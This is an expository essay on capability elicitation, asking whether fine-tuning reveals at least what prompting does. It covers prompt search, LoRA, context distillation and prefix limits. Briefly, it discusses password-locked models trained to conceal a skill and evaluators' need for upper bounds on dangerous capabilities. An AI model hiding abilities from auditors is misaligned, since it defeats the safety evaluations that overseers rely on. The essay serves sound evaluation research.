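# Why fine-tuning should find at least what prompting finds in a language model, and when it does not

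## Prompts, weights and hidden abilities

Capability elicitation means getting a language model to perform as well as it can on a task, usually to measure its ability. A model's ordinary answers are a poor guide to that ability, because the same model can do a task badly when asked one way and well when asked another. Testers therefore try to get better results by changing the prompt or by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the task. People often argue that fine-tuning should reveal every ability that prompting can, which would make it the safer way to test.

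A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text x, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output y is therefore a product over its tokens, as Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, write it:

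$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here y_t is the t-th token of the output (counting the end marker as the last), y_{<t} is everything before it, and θ is the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, has 175 billion weights.

In a French-to-English translation task, if the prompt x is just "Le chat dort.", a good output y would be "The cat is sleeping." But x contains no request for a translation. The network learned from text that people wrote, and people mostly follow a French sentence with another French sentence, so the network assigns most of the probability to French continuations. The low probability of the English sentence is weak evidence about how much French the model has learned. To raise that probability, a tester can change x or the weights θ.

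### Changing the text

Prompt search leaves the weights θ fixed and looks for a text P to put before the question x, so that the model computes p_θ(y | [P; x]) for an answer y. P can be an instruction, a description of a scene, or a set of worked examples. Using worked examples is called few-shot prompting, or in-context learning. For instance, the prompt might show some French sentences with their English translations, then the sentence to translate. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports how well prompted GPT-3 translated French to English, using BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-3 scored 21.2 with an instruction alone, 33.7 with one example and 39.2 with 64.

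Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, doubted that those numbers showed GPT-3 learning to translate from the examples, since a handful of sentence pairs is far too little to teach anyone French. They took Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model that OpenAI offered through its online interface, and varied only the prompt.

| Prompt given to the same model | BLEU, French to English |
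|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, 1 example | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format, 10 examples | 27.9 |
| Names of the two languages, each with a colon, no examples | 33.3 |
| The same colon format, 1 example | 27.6 |
| The same colon format, 10 examples | 33.4 |
| A sentence introducing a "masterful French translator", no examples | 32.9 |

A pair of labels alone scored higher than ten examples in OpenAI's format, and adding one example to the labels lowered the score. Reynolds and McDonell attributed the drop to the model treating the example as the start of a story that the next sentence should continue. The absolute scores need some caution because this was one task, and their rerun of OpenAI's no-example test scored 18.7, while OpenAI had published 22.4 for what seems to be the same model. The comparison between rows still holds, though, and the translator sentence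 produces a large gain of 14 points without changing the model's weights.

Nobody can try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens. Better search methods help, but Yu and colleagues proved that finding the best text prompt of reasonable length is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method solves every case unless P = NP. This holds even when the task is a single question with a single answer. It is a worst-case result, and the proof relies on specially constructed networks, so a good prompt for a particular real model may still be easy to find. But there is no general guarantee that a search has found the best one.

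A language model turns each token of text into a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a fixed table. A soft prompt is made of vectors that need not come from this table or correspond to any words. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a few extra vectors in front of the input and trained them directly, with θ frozen. To translate French, one would train the vectors until the English translations became likely. In an 11-billion-weight model, a soft prompt five tokens long has only 20,480 trainable numbers.

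### Changing the weights

Weight search, or fine-tuning for a task, starts from the existing weights θ₀ and adjusts them by gradient descent. The training program computes whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would improve performance, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats.

In supervised fine-tuning the material is a set of demonstrations, here French sentences x with good English translations y. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, give the usual objective, which is to make the demonstrated tokens as probable as possible:

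$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score attempts but no demonstrations. The model writes its own translation, a grader scores it (for example, 1 if correct and 0 if not), and training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. Each complete attempt, called a rollout, provides much less information than a demonstration, which carries information in every token. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that a rollout provides roughly one bit.

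Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory and compute for a large model. A LoRA adapter needs less because it freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W₀ + BA, where only B and A are trained. For a square matrix 12,288 numbers wide, as in GPT-3, a rank 2 adapter (B has two columns and A two rows) replaces about 151 million trainable numbers with 49,152. B starts at zero, so before the first step the adapted model gives the same outputs as the original. Training fewer numbers seems to reduce performance little in most cases. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1, and in supervised fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. The reinforcement learning result is less surprising given how little information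 the training supplies. They calculated that one run on 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most about 320,000 bits, while the smallest adapter for that model had 3 million trainable numbers.

Fine-tuning and prompt search can both make a model look more capable than it is. A fine-tuned model might memorise its training sentences, and the best of a hundred prompts might just happen to suit the twenty sentences used to compare them. Testers can guard against this by measuring on a held-out set. With 1,000 sentence pairs, for example, they might search using 800 and measure on the other 200. For text prompts, Yu and colleagues showed that the number of examples needed for a result to carry over to new examples grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length.

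A held-out score is easiest to interpret when the data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every training and test example is a separate draw from the same source. Training on parliamentary speeches and testing on text messages would break this condition. Randomly splitting the data helps, but when there are few examples, the two halves can still differ in important ways. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, a developer randomly divides ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task and that task is in the test half, the training set contains no example of the problem.

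### What it means to have an ability

The answer to "can this model translate French?" changes from row to row in the table of BLEU scores. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), which tests elicitation on models trained to conceal a skill, gives informal definitions that separate the different senses of "can".

A model **exhibits** a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs that are representative of the task. This depends on the prompt.

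A model **possesses** a capability if it shows that capability under some reasonable prompt. Prompts that effectively supply the capability themselves don't count as reasonable. For example, a reasonable prompt for translating single French words into English could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary, because a model with no French could then succeed by looking the words up.

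A capability is **hidden** from a developer or an auditor if the model has it but they don't know a prompt that brings it out. A user who stumbled on the right wording may be familiar with a capability that is hidden from the auditor. A "latent capability" is nearly the same thing, but the term doesn't refer to a particular observer. It means an ability the model has but does not show under the prompts tried so far.

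A model's capabilities can be hidden unintentionally. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who introduced themselves that way would have underestimated what those models could do.

Much depends here on what counts as "reasonable", and the boundary is unclear. Sixty-four translated sentences in a prompt contain some French, though far less than a dictionary. Reynolds and McDonell think such examples mostly point the model to knowledge it already has, while Brown and colleagues leave open whether a model learns from examples or merely recognises the task. A whole grammar book is much more like a dictionary. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) examines a real case, using a published grammar of Kalamang. If a model translated Kalamang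 well with that book in its prompt, we could hardly say that its weights contained knowledge of the language, but we could say that they contained the ability to use a grammar.

The definition also counts only abilities that prompts can elicit. If an ability appears after a little fine-tuning but under no reasonable prompt, the model does not possess it in this sense. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this. Their definition covers what someone could exploit through an ordinary text interface, but not what someone with access to the weights could add.

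### Why evaluators want an upper bound

Success and failure carry different amounts of information. If a prompt gets good translations out of a model, the model can translate, and no later experiment will undo that. If a prompt gets bad ones, the tester has learned that this prompt failed. Write S(θ₀, P) for the average score of the original model with prompt P. For any prompt P that a tester actually tried,

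$$S(\theta_0, P) \le \max_{P'} S(\theta_0, P')$$

where P′ ranges over all reasonable prompts. The measured score is a lower bound on what the model can do, and the gap to the true maximum is unknown. More prompts can raise the lower bound but never turn it into an upper one.

Underestimating a model hardly matters for a translation service, since the customer cares about how it performs with the prompt in use. It matters much more for a task like helping to build a weapon, because the developer wants grounds for saying that the model can't do it. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that underestimating a model in such cases could lead to catastrophic decisions about deployment. At least one developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists both prompt engineering and fine-tuning as ways to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". Redwood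 Research defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on performance. Its essay describes two ways a model could produce a better result after the test. Someone might work harder on the model than the testers did, or an ordinary input during use might happen to trigger behaviour that the test inputs did not.

This also happens with models newer than those of 2020. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard setup, in which it carried forward notes that it chose to keep, and 98.6% with a setup that preserved its internal reasoning state between requests. The setups differed in the software around the model, not only in the wording of a prompt, but the problem for an evaluator is the same. *Frontier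 Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration if it omits how the testers elicited those capabilities.

An upper bound therefore has to come from an argument that no prompt would do much better than the best result so far.

### The dominance claim

The dominance claim supplies such a reason. The claim is that if any reasonable prompt would get a model to perform a task well, then fine-tuning the model on that task should get it to perform at least as well, even if nobody ever finds the prompt. If θ* is the set of weights that fine-tuning reaches and P₀ is a plain statement of the task, then S(θ*, P₀) ≥ S(θ₀, P) for every reasonable P. A French evaluation would no longer depend on someone thinking of the masterful-translator prompt. The tester would fine-tune the model on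 translations, measure its performance on held-out sentences, and treat the result as a ceiling on what any reasonable prompt could have revealed. *The Elicitation Game*, a comparison of elicitation techniques, supports a more cautious version of the claim, recommending fine-tuning as the preferred method for capability evaluations where it is possible.

The claim has four main exceptions. The model may have too few examples, or too few successful attempts, to learn from. Training on final answers alone may lead the model to skip the reasoning it would otherwise have written out first. Fine-tuning may damage other skills the task depends on, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. And the training tasks may be narrower than the evaluation tasks, so that what the model learns does not carry over.

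## Why every prompt should have a counterpart in the weights

The case for the dominance claim starts from the fact that a prompt affects a model's outputs only by giving it extra text to condition on. A prompt P changes the distribution over outputs from p_θ₀(y | x) to p_θ₀(y | [P; x]). Fine-tuning also changes this distribution, so the question is whether a change of weights can always do what a prompt does.

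The argument has two versions. The exact version keeps the prompt in place while the weights change. It is a proof, but it covers too little to give evaluators the upper bound they want. The stronger version removes the prompt and would give them that bound, but it depends on an assumption about how networks behave.

### The exact version

As before, S(θ, P) is the average score on a task of a model with weights θ and prompt P.

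1. With the grader and the sampling settings fixed, the average score depends only on θ and P.
2. Prompt search considers the pairs (θ₀, P), where P is any reasonable prompt.
3. A joint search over weights and prompts considers all pairs (θ, P), and the unchanged weights θ₀ are among the candidates.
4. The maximum over a set is at least as large as the maximum over any part of that set.

It follows that

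$$\max_{\theta,\,P} S(\theta, P) \;\ge\; \max_{P} S(\theta_0, P)$$

This argument uses no facts about transformers, so it holds for any architecture and any way of scoring. It also holds when fine-tuning is restricted to LoRA adapters, because an adapter with B = 0 leaves the weights unchanged.

The trouble is that nobody can search over all pairs. Suppose a tester of Curie, the smaller GPT-3 model from the table of translation scores, knows only OpenAI's prompt format, which scored 18.7 with no examples. The tester keeps that format and fine-tunes. The exact version guarantees that the best weights for this format score at least 18.7. It does not guarantee the 33.3 that the untrained model reached with the two language names and colons, because that prompt is no longer among the candidates. To cover prompts that nobody has thought of, the tester would have to search over prompts again, which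 is the job that fine-tuning was supposed to take over. (The exact version does justify starting fine-tuning from the best known prompt, a procedure with its own section below.)

### The stronger version

An upper bound on unknown prompts requires different premises. Here, x can include a plain statement of the task.

1. A prompt affects the score only by changing the distribution over outputs.
2. For every reasonable prompt P there are weights θ_P that give nearly the same distribution without it: p_θ_P(y | x) ≈ p_θ₀(y | [P; x]) across the inputs of the task.
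3. Two models with nearly the same distribution over outputs get nearly the same average score.
4. Fine-tuning on the task finds weights that score at least as well as every such θ_P.

If all four hold, the fine-tuned model does at least about as well as the original model does with any reasonable prompt. P must be one text used for every input. If a helper wrote a new hint for each question, θ_P would also have to do the helper's work.

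The step from similar distributions to similar scores is a theorem, once "nearly the same" has a measure. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence between p and q is zero only when they are identical. Let D be the divergence averaged over inputs, measured with natural logarithms. If scores lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average scores differ by at most √(D/2). A divergence of 0.02 allows a gap of at most 0.1, or ten percentage points. But D is measured over whole outputs, and divergence adds up over tokens, so small mismatches can accumulate more in a long answer. For a 200-token answer, a total of 0.02 means an average of only 0.0001 per token, which is a close match. The bound is a worst case, and many differences in wording won't matter to a grader.

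This section covers only the claim that the counterpart θ_P exists, and the next section discusses whether training finds good enough weights.

### Context distillation

The most direct way to show that a prompt has a counterpart is to build one. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced context distillation, which trains a copy of the model without the prompt (the student) to match the original model with the prompt (the teacher). *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) gives the loss as an average over inputs:

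$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(y \mid [P; x]) \,\big\|\, p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Zero loss would mean an exact counterpart on those inputs.

Distillation is different from training on the text of the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with the list 1, 2, …, 63. A model with that list in its prompt predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning a model on the list teaches it that such lists are common, but doesn't lead it to begin its next output with 64. Distillation can carry over the prediction of 64 because it trains on the prompt's effect on the outputs.

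To distill the masterful-translator prompt, the original model would translate a French sentence with the prompt in place. At every token of the translation, the training program would compute two next-token distributions, one from the original model with the prompt and one from the student without it. Gradient descent would then move the student's distribution towards the original model's, and the process would repeat, roughly in this way, with new sentences. The choice of sentences matters because the student only learns to match the prompted model on inputs like those. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) lists strings generated by a rule, a pool of unlabelled data, and samples from a language model as possible sources.

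Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, used this procedure with a LoRA adapter on Llama 3. For six benchmarks of maths, coding and general questions, they distilled prompts of worked examples with written-out reasoning. The student, with no examples in its prompt, came within 1.4 percentage points of the prompted model on all six. For prompts that gave an instruction, such as always to sound sad, it came within 8%. Askell and colleagues distilled a prompt made of fourteen example conversations. People who compared the two versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence of some degradation.

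A student can also outperform its teacher. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) changed the method in two ways. They had the student write the practice outputs itself, since it will later have to continue its own text, and they reversed the order of the two distributions in the divergence. For maths and games, the prompts were lists of lessons that a model had drawn from earlier attempts. For medical questions and detecting harmful text, they were instructions that other researchers had optimised.

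| Task and model | Accuracy with no prompt | With the prompt | After distillation, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake (a grid game), Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing game), Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 53.9 |
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 76.3 |
| Harmful text, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 79.6 |

Ye and colleagues attribute the student's lead to the training problems, which the prompted model never saw. Some of the lead on maths and games probably comes from selection, because they saved the student after every second training step and kept the version with the highest test accuracy. With only 128 test games, chance moves a score near 50% by about four points. But the rise from 9.4% to 53.9% is too large for selection to explain, so the weights evidently absorbed most or all of what the prompt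 contributed.

Bhargava and colleagues also tested the distilled model with the prompt restored, and on some benchmarks it scored higher than the original model with the same prompt. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, the distilled model with the prompt scored 1.4 points above the 79.6% that Meta had published for Llama 3 with the same examples. The exact version allows for this, since a tester can change the weights and keep the prompt.

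All of these researchers started with a known prompt and used it to produce the training signal, which a tester who hasn't found the prompt cannot do. So distillation is good evidence that counterparts exist, at least for ordinary prompts, but much weaker evidence that training on the task alone would find them.

### Why the match is approximate

To see why distillation usually leaves some loss, we need to look at where the prompt goes inside the network. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. In the attention layer, every position j has a key k_j and a value v_j, both of which are vectors. Position i has a query q_i, and its output is a weighted average of values:

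$$t_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_r \exp(q_i \cdot k_r)}$$

(This leaves out a scaling constant.) The better a key matches the query, the more its value counts. A prompt adds keys and values that every later position can use. For instance, if the prompt is a small dictionary, a word in the question can match the key of its entry and retrieve the translation. Without the prompt, those keys and values are gone, and fixed weights have to reproduce the result of every lookup an input might require.

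*Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the ordinary attention weights cannot do this exactly, even in a simplified "linear" form of attention. In that form, the prompt adds a fixed matrix to a sum that the layer computes from its input. If the input vectors are all zero, the sum is zero for any key and value weights, because those weights multiply the input, but the prompt's matrix is generally not zero. Chen and colleagues therefore added a bias matrix to the layer to store the prompt's contribution, which makes the conversion exact. For the exponential weighting above, which most models use, their conversion is only approximate. In tests on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, it preserved part of the prompt's effect.

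### A prompt as a change to the MLP

The MLP has more room. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a prompt's effect on a block is equal to that of a specific change to the MLP's weights. Let a be the output of the attention layer at some token without the prompt, a_P the output with it, and W the first weight matrix of the MLP. The MLP starts by multiplying its input by W. To make up for the missing prompt, we need a change ΔW such that (W + ΔW)a = W a_P. The smallest one is

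$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_P - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying ΔW by a gives the missing term, W(a_P − a). ΔW is a column times a row, so it has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA adapter. Real blocks also pass their input around each layer through a "skip connection", and to handle this, Dherin and colleagues add a change to a bias vector. They extended the result to a stack of blocks and checked it on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where the intermediate outputs agreed to about one part in a million. On the same kind of task, they found that these weight changes reduced the error at a similar rate to ordinary gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, and that the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions.

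This looks like a proof that every prompt has a counterpart. The catch is that a and a_P depend on the token being processed, so ΔW does too. A small example shows how much this matters. Let W be the identity matrix and let the vectors have two entries. Suppose the prompt turns a = (1, 0) into (1, 1) at one token, and a = (0, 1) into (1, 1) at another. The changes for the two tokens are

$$\Delta W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

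ΔW₁ has no effect on the token with a = (0, 1). Adding both changes to W gives a matrix that works for both tokens, but it also sends any token with a = (1, 1) to (2, 2). If the prompt would have sent that token anywhere else, no single matrix can match the prompt on all three, because a linear map on two-entry vectors is fixed once we know what it does to two independent ones. Real layers are thousands of entries wide, so one matrix can match the prompt on thousands of independent vectors, but these layers have to process far more different tokens in context than that.

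*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the theorem to all positions and to the placement of normalisation layers that current models use. In this version, each position needs its own change, and the result covers only one generated token, so a twenty-token answer would need new changes at every step. Dherin and colleagues conclude that a single fixed update generally can't represent a prompt exactly.

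By itself, the theorem gives the stronger version little support. For any nonzero vector a and any target vector, some rank-1 matrix maps a to the target, whether or not the network has learned anything. The theorem therefore holds for untrained networks and for architectures without attention. The stronger version depends on how well one fixed weight change approximates all the separate ones.

In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. They ran the model on a set of examples with and without an instruction, recorded the differences in the attention outputs, and used least squares to fit one matrix per layer to those differences. They then removed the instruction.

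| Task | Accuracy with the prompt | Fixed weight change, no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying a few numbers | 100 | 100 |
| French word to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Spanish word to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Country to capital city | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Made-up dictionary, 4 entries | 100 | 100 |
| Made-up dictionary, 32 entries | 100 | 91 |

The arithmetic instructions needed only ten examples. The dictionary results fit the picture of attention as memory, since accuracy fell as the number of entries to store rose. Accuracy also fell sharply when the questions were worded differently from the examples, so the match held only near the inputs used for fitting. The drop on capitals is harder to explain, because the model already knows many capitals and the prompt only has to elicit them. It shows that even a short, simple prompt can be hard to replace. But Mazzawi and colleagues used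 a formula to fit each layer and never trained on the final answers, so some other set of weights probably does much better. Context distillation, which does train on outputs, came much closer on most of its tasks.

### What a prompt cannot do

A prompt would be easier to replace if there were limits on what it could do. Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found such a limit. They studied prefixes, which generalise soft prompts by placing trained vectors in front of the input at every layer. Take a prefix with a single vector s at position 0. It adds one term to the denominator of the attention formula and leaves the numerators for the input's own tokens alone. The attention that token i gives to another input token j becomes

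$$A^{P}_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(1 - A^{P}_{i0})$$

where A^P_i0 is the attention that goes to the prefix. Every weight on the input shrinks by the same factor. If "dort" gives "chat" three times as much attention as "Le" in the first layer, it will still do so after any prefix, although all three may lose attention to the prefix. The layer's output becomes

$$t^{P}_i = A^{P}_{i0}\, W_V s + (1 - A^{P}_{i0})\, t_i$$

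with W_V the matrix that produces values. In other words, the prefix pulls the old output towards a fixed vector. Fine-tuning can change the matrices that produce queries and keys, and so can rearrange the attention itself.

Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers to show the consequences. One learned to sort digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a trained prefix got 0%. Another model had learned four tasks (both sorting orders, adding one and adding two), and nothing in its input indicated which to do. A prefix could select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix achieved 93% accuracy on a new combination, sorting and then adding one. But a prefix failed to make the model count how often each digit occurred, which needed a skill the model had never learned.

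The theorem only compares attention within one layer, given the same inputs to that layer. A prefix that changes the first layer's output also changes the second layer's input, so it can alter that layer's attention pattern, though less freely than fine-tuning can. Petrov and colleagues used toy problems and left open how far their results apply to large models.

The theorem also doesn't support the stronger version, because it gives an example of something that weights can do and prompts can't. The dominance claim requires that weights can do whatever prompts can. The formula for t^P_i helps here, because the prefix's effect depends on the input only through the number A^P_i0. If that number were the same for every input, we could reproduce the prefix's effect on the layer exactly by rescaling the value weights and adding a constant vector. Petrov and colleagues report that attention to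 their trained prefixes stayed nearly constant across inputs. A prompt that acts as a general instruction may well be close to this case, but a dictionary is not, because each word has to draw on a different entry.

### Can prompts be universal?

Other theorems seem to make prompts far more powerful. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved that for any desired accuracy there is a transformer that soft prompts can steer into approximating every sequence-to-sequence function whose output changes at no more than a set rate as the input changes (a Lipschitz function). If prompts can do this much, some of them might have no counterpart in the weights.

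The proof makes the result much less worrying. Wang and colleagues divide the inputs and outputs into a grid, so that only finitely many functions remain, and build a transformer that contains all of them. The soft prompt is an index that selects one. Such a transformer is nothing like a model trained on text, and fine-tuning could presumably build the chosen index into its weights. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the required network to one layer with one attention head, but this construction needs enormous prompts. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) calculated that using it to memorise just two input–output pairs would take a prompt of size more than 10^(10^640).

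Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, explains why universality is compatible with the theorem about attention patterns. A suitable transformer can approximate any smooth function without rearranging its attention over the input, because attention to the prompt is enough. He concludes that prompting can, in principle, be as expressive as retraining. This is consistent with the dominance claim, which only requires fine-tuning to do at least as well as prompting.

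Prompts are more limited in a given transformer with ordinary weights. Wang and colleagues constructed a dataset of two examples that no soft prompt of any length can make a single-layer transformer fit exactly. Both examples contain the same token but require different outputs at that token's position. The prompt pulls the token in the same direction in both examples, but the required outputs lie in incompatible directions. The proof assumes, among other things, that the attention matrices have full rank and that only a few inputs to the MLP lead to each required output.

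Meyer and colleagues proved that the number of input–output pairs a transformer can reliably memorise from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. Their proof covers transformers of any depth with any weights, provided the token vectors have bounded size. (Like Wang and colleagues, they leave out layer normalisation.) The network and the size of the vectors also set a ceiling beyond which a longer prompt doesn't help. All these limits on soft prompts apply to text prompts too, because every text prompt is also a soft prompt. So a prompt in a real model can add only a limited amount of new information, and its counterpart in the weights needs to store only a limited amount.

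### Counting the information

We can make a rough comparison between what a text prompt contains and what a small change to the weights can hold. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, choosing one token takes log₂(128,000) ≈ 17 bits. A prompt of 200 tokens therefore carries at most

$$200 \times \log_2(128{,}000) \approx 3{,}400 \text{ bits}$$

A rank-8 LoRA adapter on one 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix consists of two thin matrices with a total of 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 trainable numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up about a million bits, roughly 300 times as much as the prompt. The usable capacity is smaller because many settings of those numbers produce the same behaviour. But even one usable bit per number would be 19 times as many bits as the prompt contains, and a large model has hundreds of matrices to adapt.

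The figure for the prompt is also an overestimate, because different prompts often have the same effect. When Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta, each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt, they got only 24,426 different completions. Long prompts, however, can exceed the adapter's capacity. If each number in the adapter holds one usable bit, a text of about 3,900 tokens would fill it, and a whole grammar book would require adapting many more matrices.

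Lack of space is therefore not a good reason to doubt that an ordinary prompt has a counterpart. But having enough space doesn't prove that the counterpart exists, because what trainable parameters can do depends on where they act in the network. In the digit-counting task, Petrov and colleagues compared a prefix of twelve vectors with a rank-1 LoRA adapter that had exactly as many trainable parameters. The adapter reached 92% accuracy and the prefix 0%.

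The count is even weaker evidence that training will find good weights. An adapter with room for a million bits has an enormous number of possible settings, and gradient descent tries only the few along its path. Ye and colleagues found a case where training missed good weights that existed. Their Sokoban student reached 53.9% when it learned from a fixed, prompted copy of the model, but only 18.8% when the prompted copy changed along with the student during training.

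## Why existing weights may still not be found

Training can fail to find good weights even when they exist, as with the stalled Sokoban student. In a clearer case, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer from scratch to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. After ordinary training on 80,800 problems and their answers, it got about 1% of new problems right. With a different training method, the same architecture got all of them right.

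The successful recipe starts with the working written out between the problem and the answer. For 12 × 34, the working is 48, then 360, then the running total 408. After each pass through the data, the recipe deletes eight more tokens of working, until only problems and answers remain. By the end, both networks are doing the same task in the same format. The recipe's success therefore shows that weights that solve the task exist, even though ordinary training doesn't reach them.

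To see where it gets stuck, write each number with its last digit first, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units. Digit k of the product is c_k, the carry is r_k, and m_k is the running sum that determines both (missing digits and the first carry count as zero):

$$m_k = r_{k-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{k} a_i\, b_{k-i}, \qquad r_k = \lfloor m_k / 10 \rfloor, \qquad c_k = m_k - 10\, r_k$$

The units digit needs only one product, while digit c₃ needs four, plus a carry that depends on six more. Ordinary training quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, later learned c₂, and never learned the other four. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network was in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the training loss. A twelve-layer network failed in the same way. But when they also trained the small network to predict the running sum m_k at each digit, it reached 99% accuracy.

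The experiment proves that ordinary training can miss good weights that exist, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens in large pretrained models. This network had no earlier training, while elicitation starts from a model that may already have the ability. Bai and colleagues also mention a fine-tuned model with 2 billion weights that reached 95% on multiplication.

### Three parts of the shortfall

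Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model and then measures it with a plain statement of the task, and write S(θ) for the resulting score. Let θ_S be the weights with the highest score. Let θ_J be the weights that do best on the training objective with unlimited data, and θ_n the weights that do best on it with the tester's n examples. As before, θ* is the set of weights that fine-tuning actually reaches. Then

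$$S(\theta_S) - S(\theta^*) = \underbrace{S(\theta_S) - S(\theta_J)}_{\text{objective}} + \underbrace{S(\theta_J) - S(\theta_n)}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{S(\theta_n) - S(\theta^*)}_{\text{optimiser}}$$

This is a variant of the standard split in learning theory, which *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews. The standard split divides a trained network's error into approximation error (the best the architecture can represent falls short of the ideal), statistical error (the data are a finite sample) and optimisation error (training doesn't reach the lowest possible loss on that sample). Approximation error corresponds to the question of whether good weights exist. The standard split has no part for the objective, because it measures error with the same loss used in training.

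The objective part can't be negative, because no weights beat θ_S, but the other parts can. For instance, stopping early may improve the held-out score if further training would only make the model memorise the examples.

The dominance claim holds as long as the shortfall is no bigger than the margin by which the best weights outscore the best prompt, and that margin may be large. But existing theory does little to bound the shortfall. Many of the guarantees that Jiao and colleagues review assume that the optimisation error is zero, and the ones that cover all three errors are for networks with a special parallel structure.

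**The training objective differs from the score.** Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the exact wording of the demonstrations, but the tester usually cares only whether the answer is right. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the example of 2 + 2, where "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct but a teacher may prefer one of them. They studied a simple linear model that has two possible answers, each with several wordings, and outputs the highest-scoring wording. If the teacher nearly always words one answer the same way but varies the wording of the other, training can raise the favoured wording's score so much that the model outputs it even when the other answer is correct. They proved that, under certain conditions, a limited amount of supervised training on only correct demonstrations can introduce errors into a model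 that started with none. Reinforcement learning introduced no errors in the same setting. It is unclear how large the effect is in a real language model.

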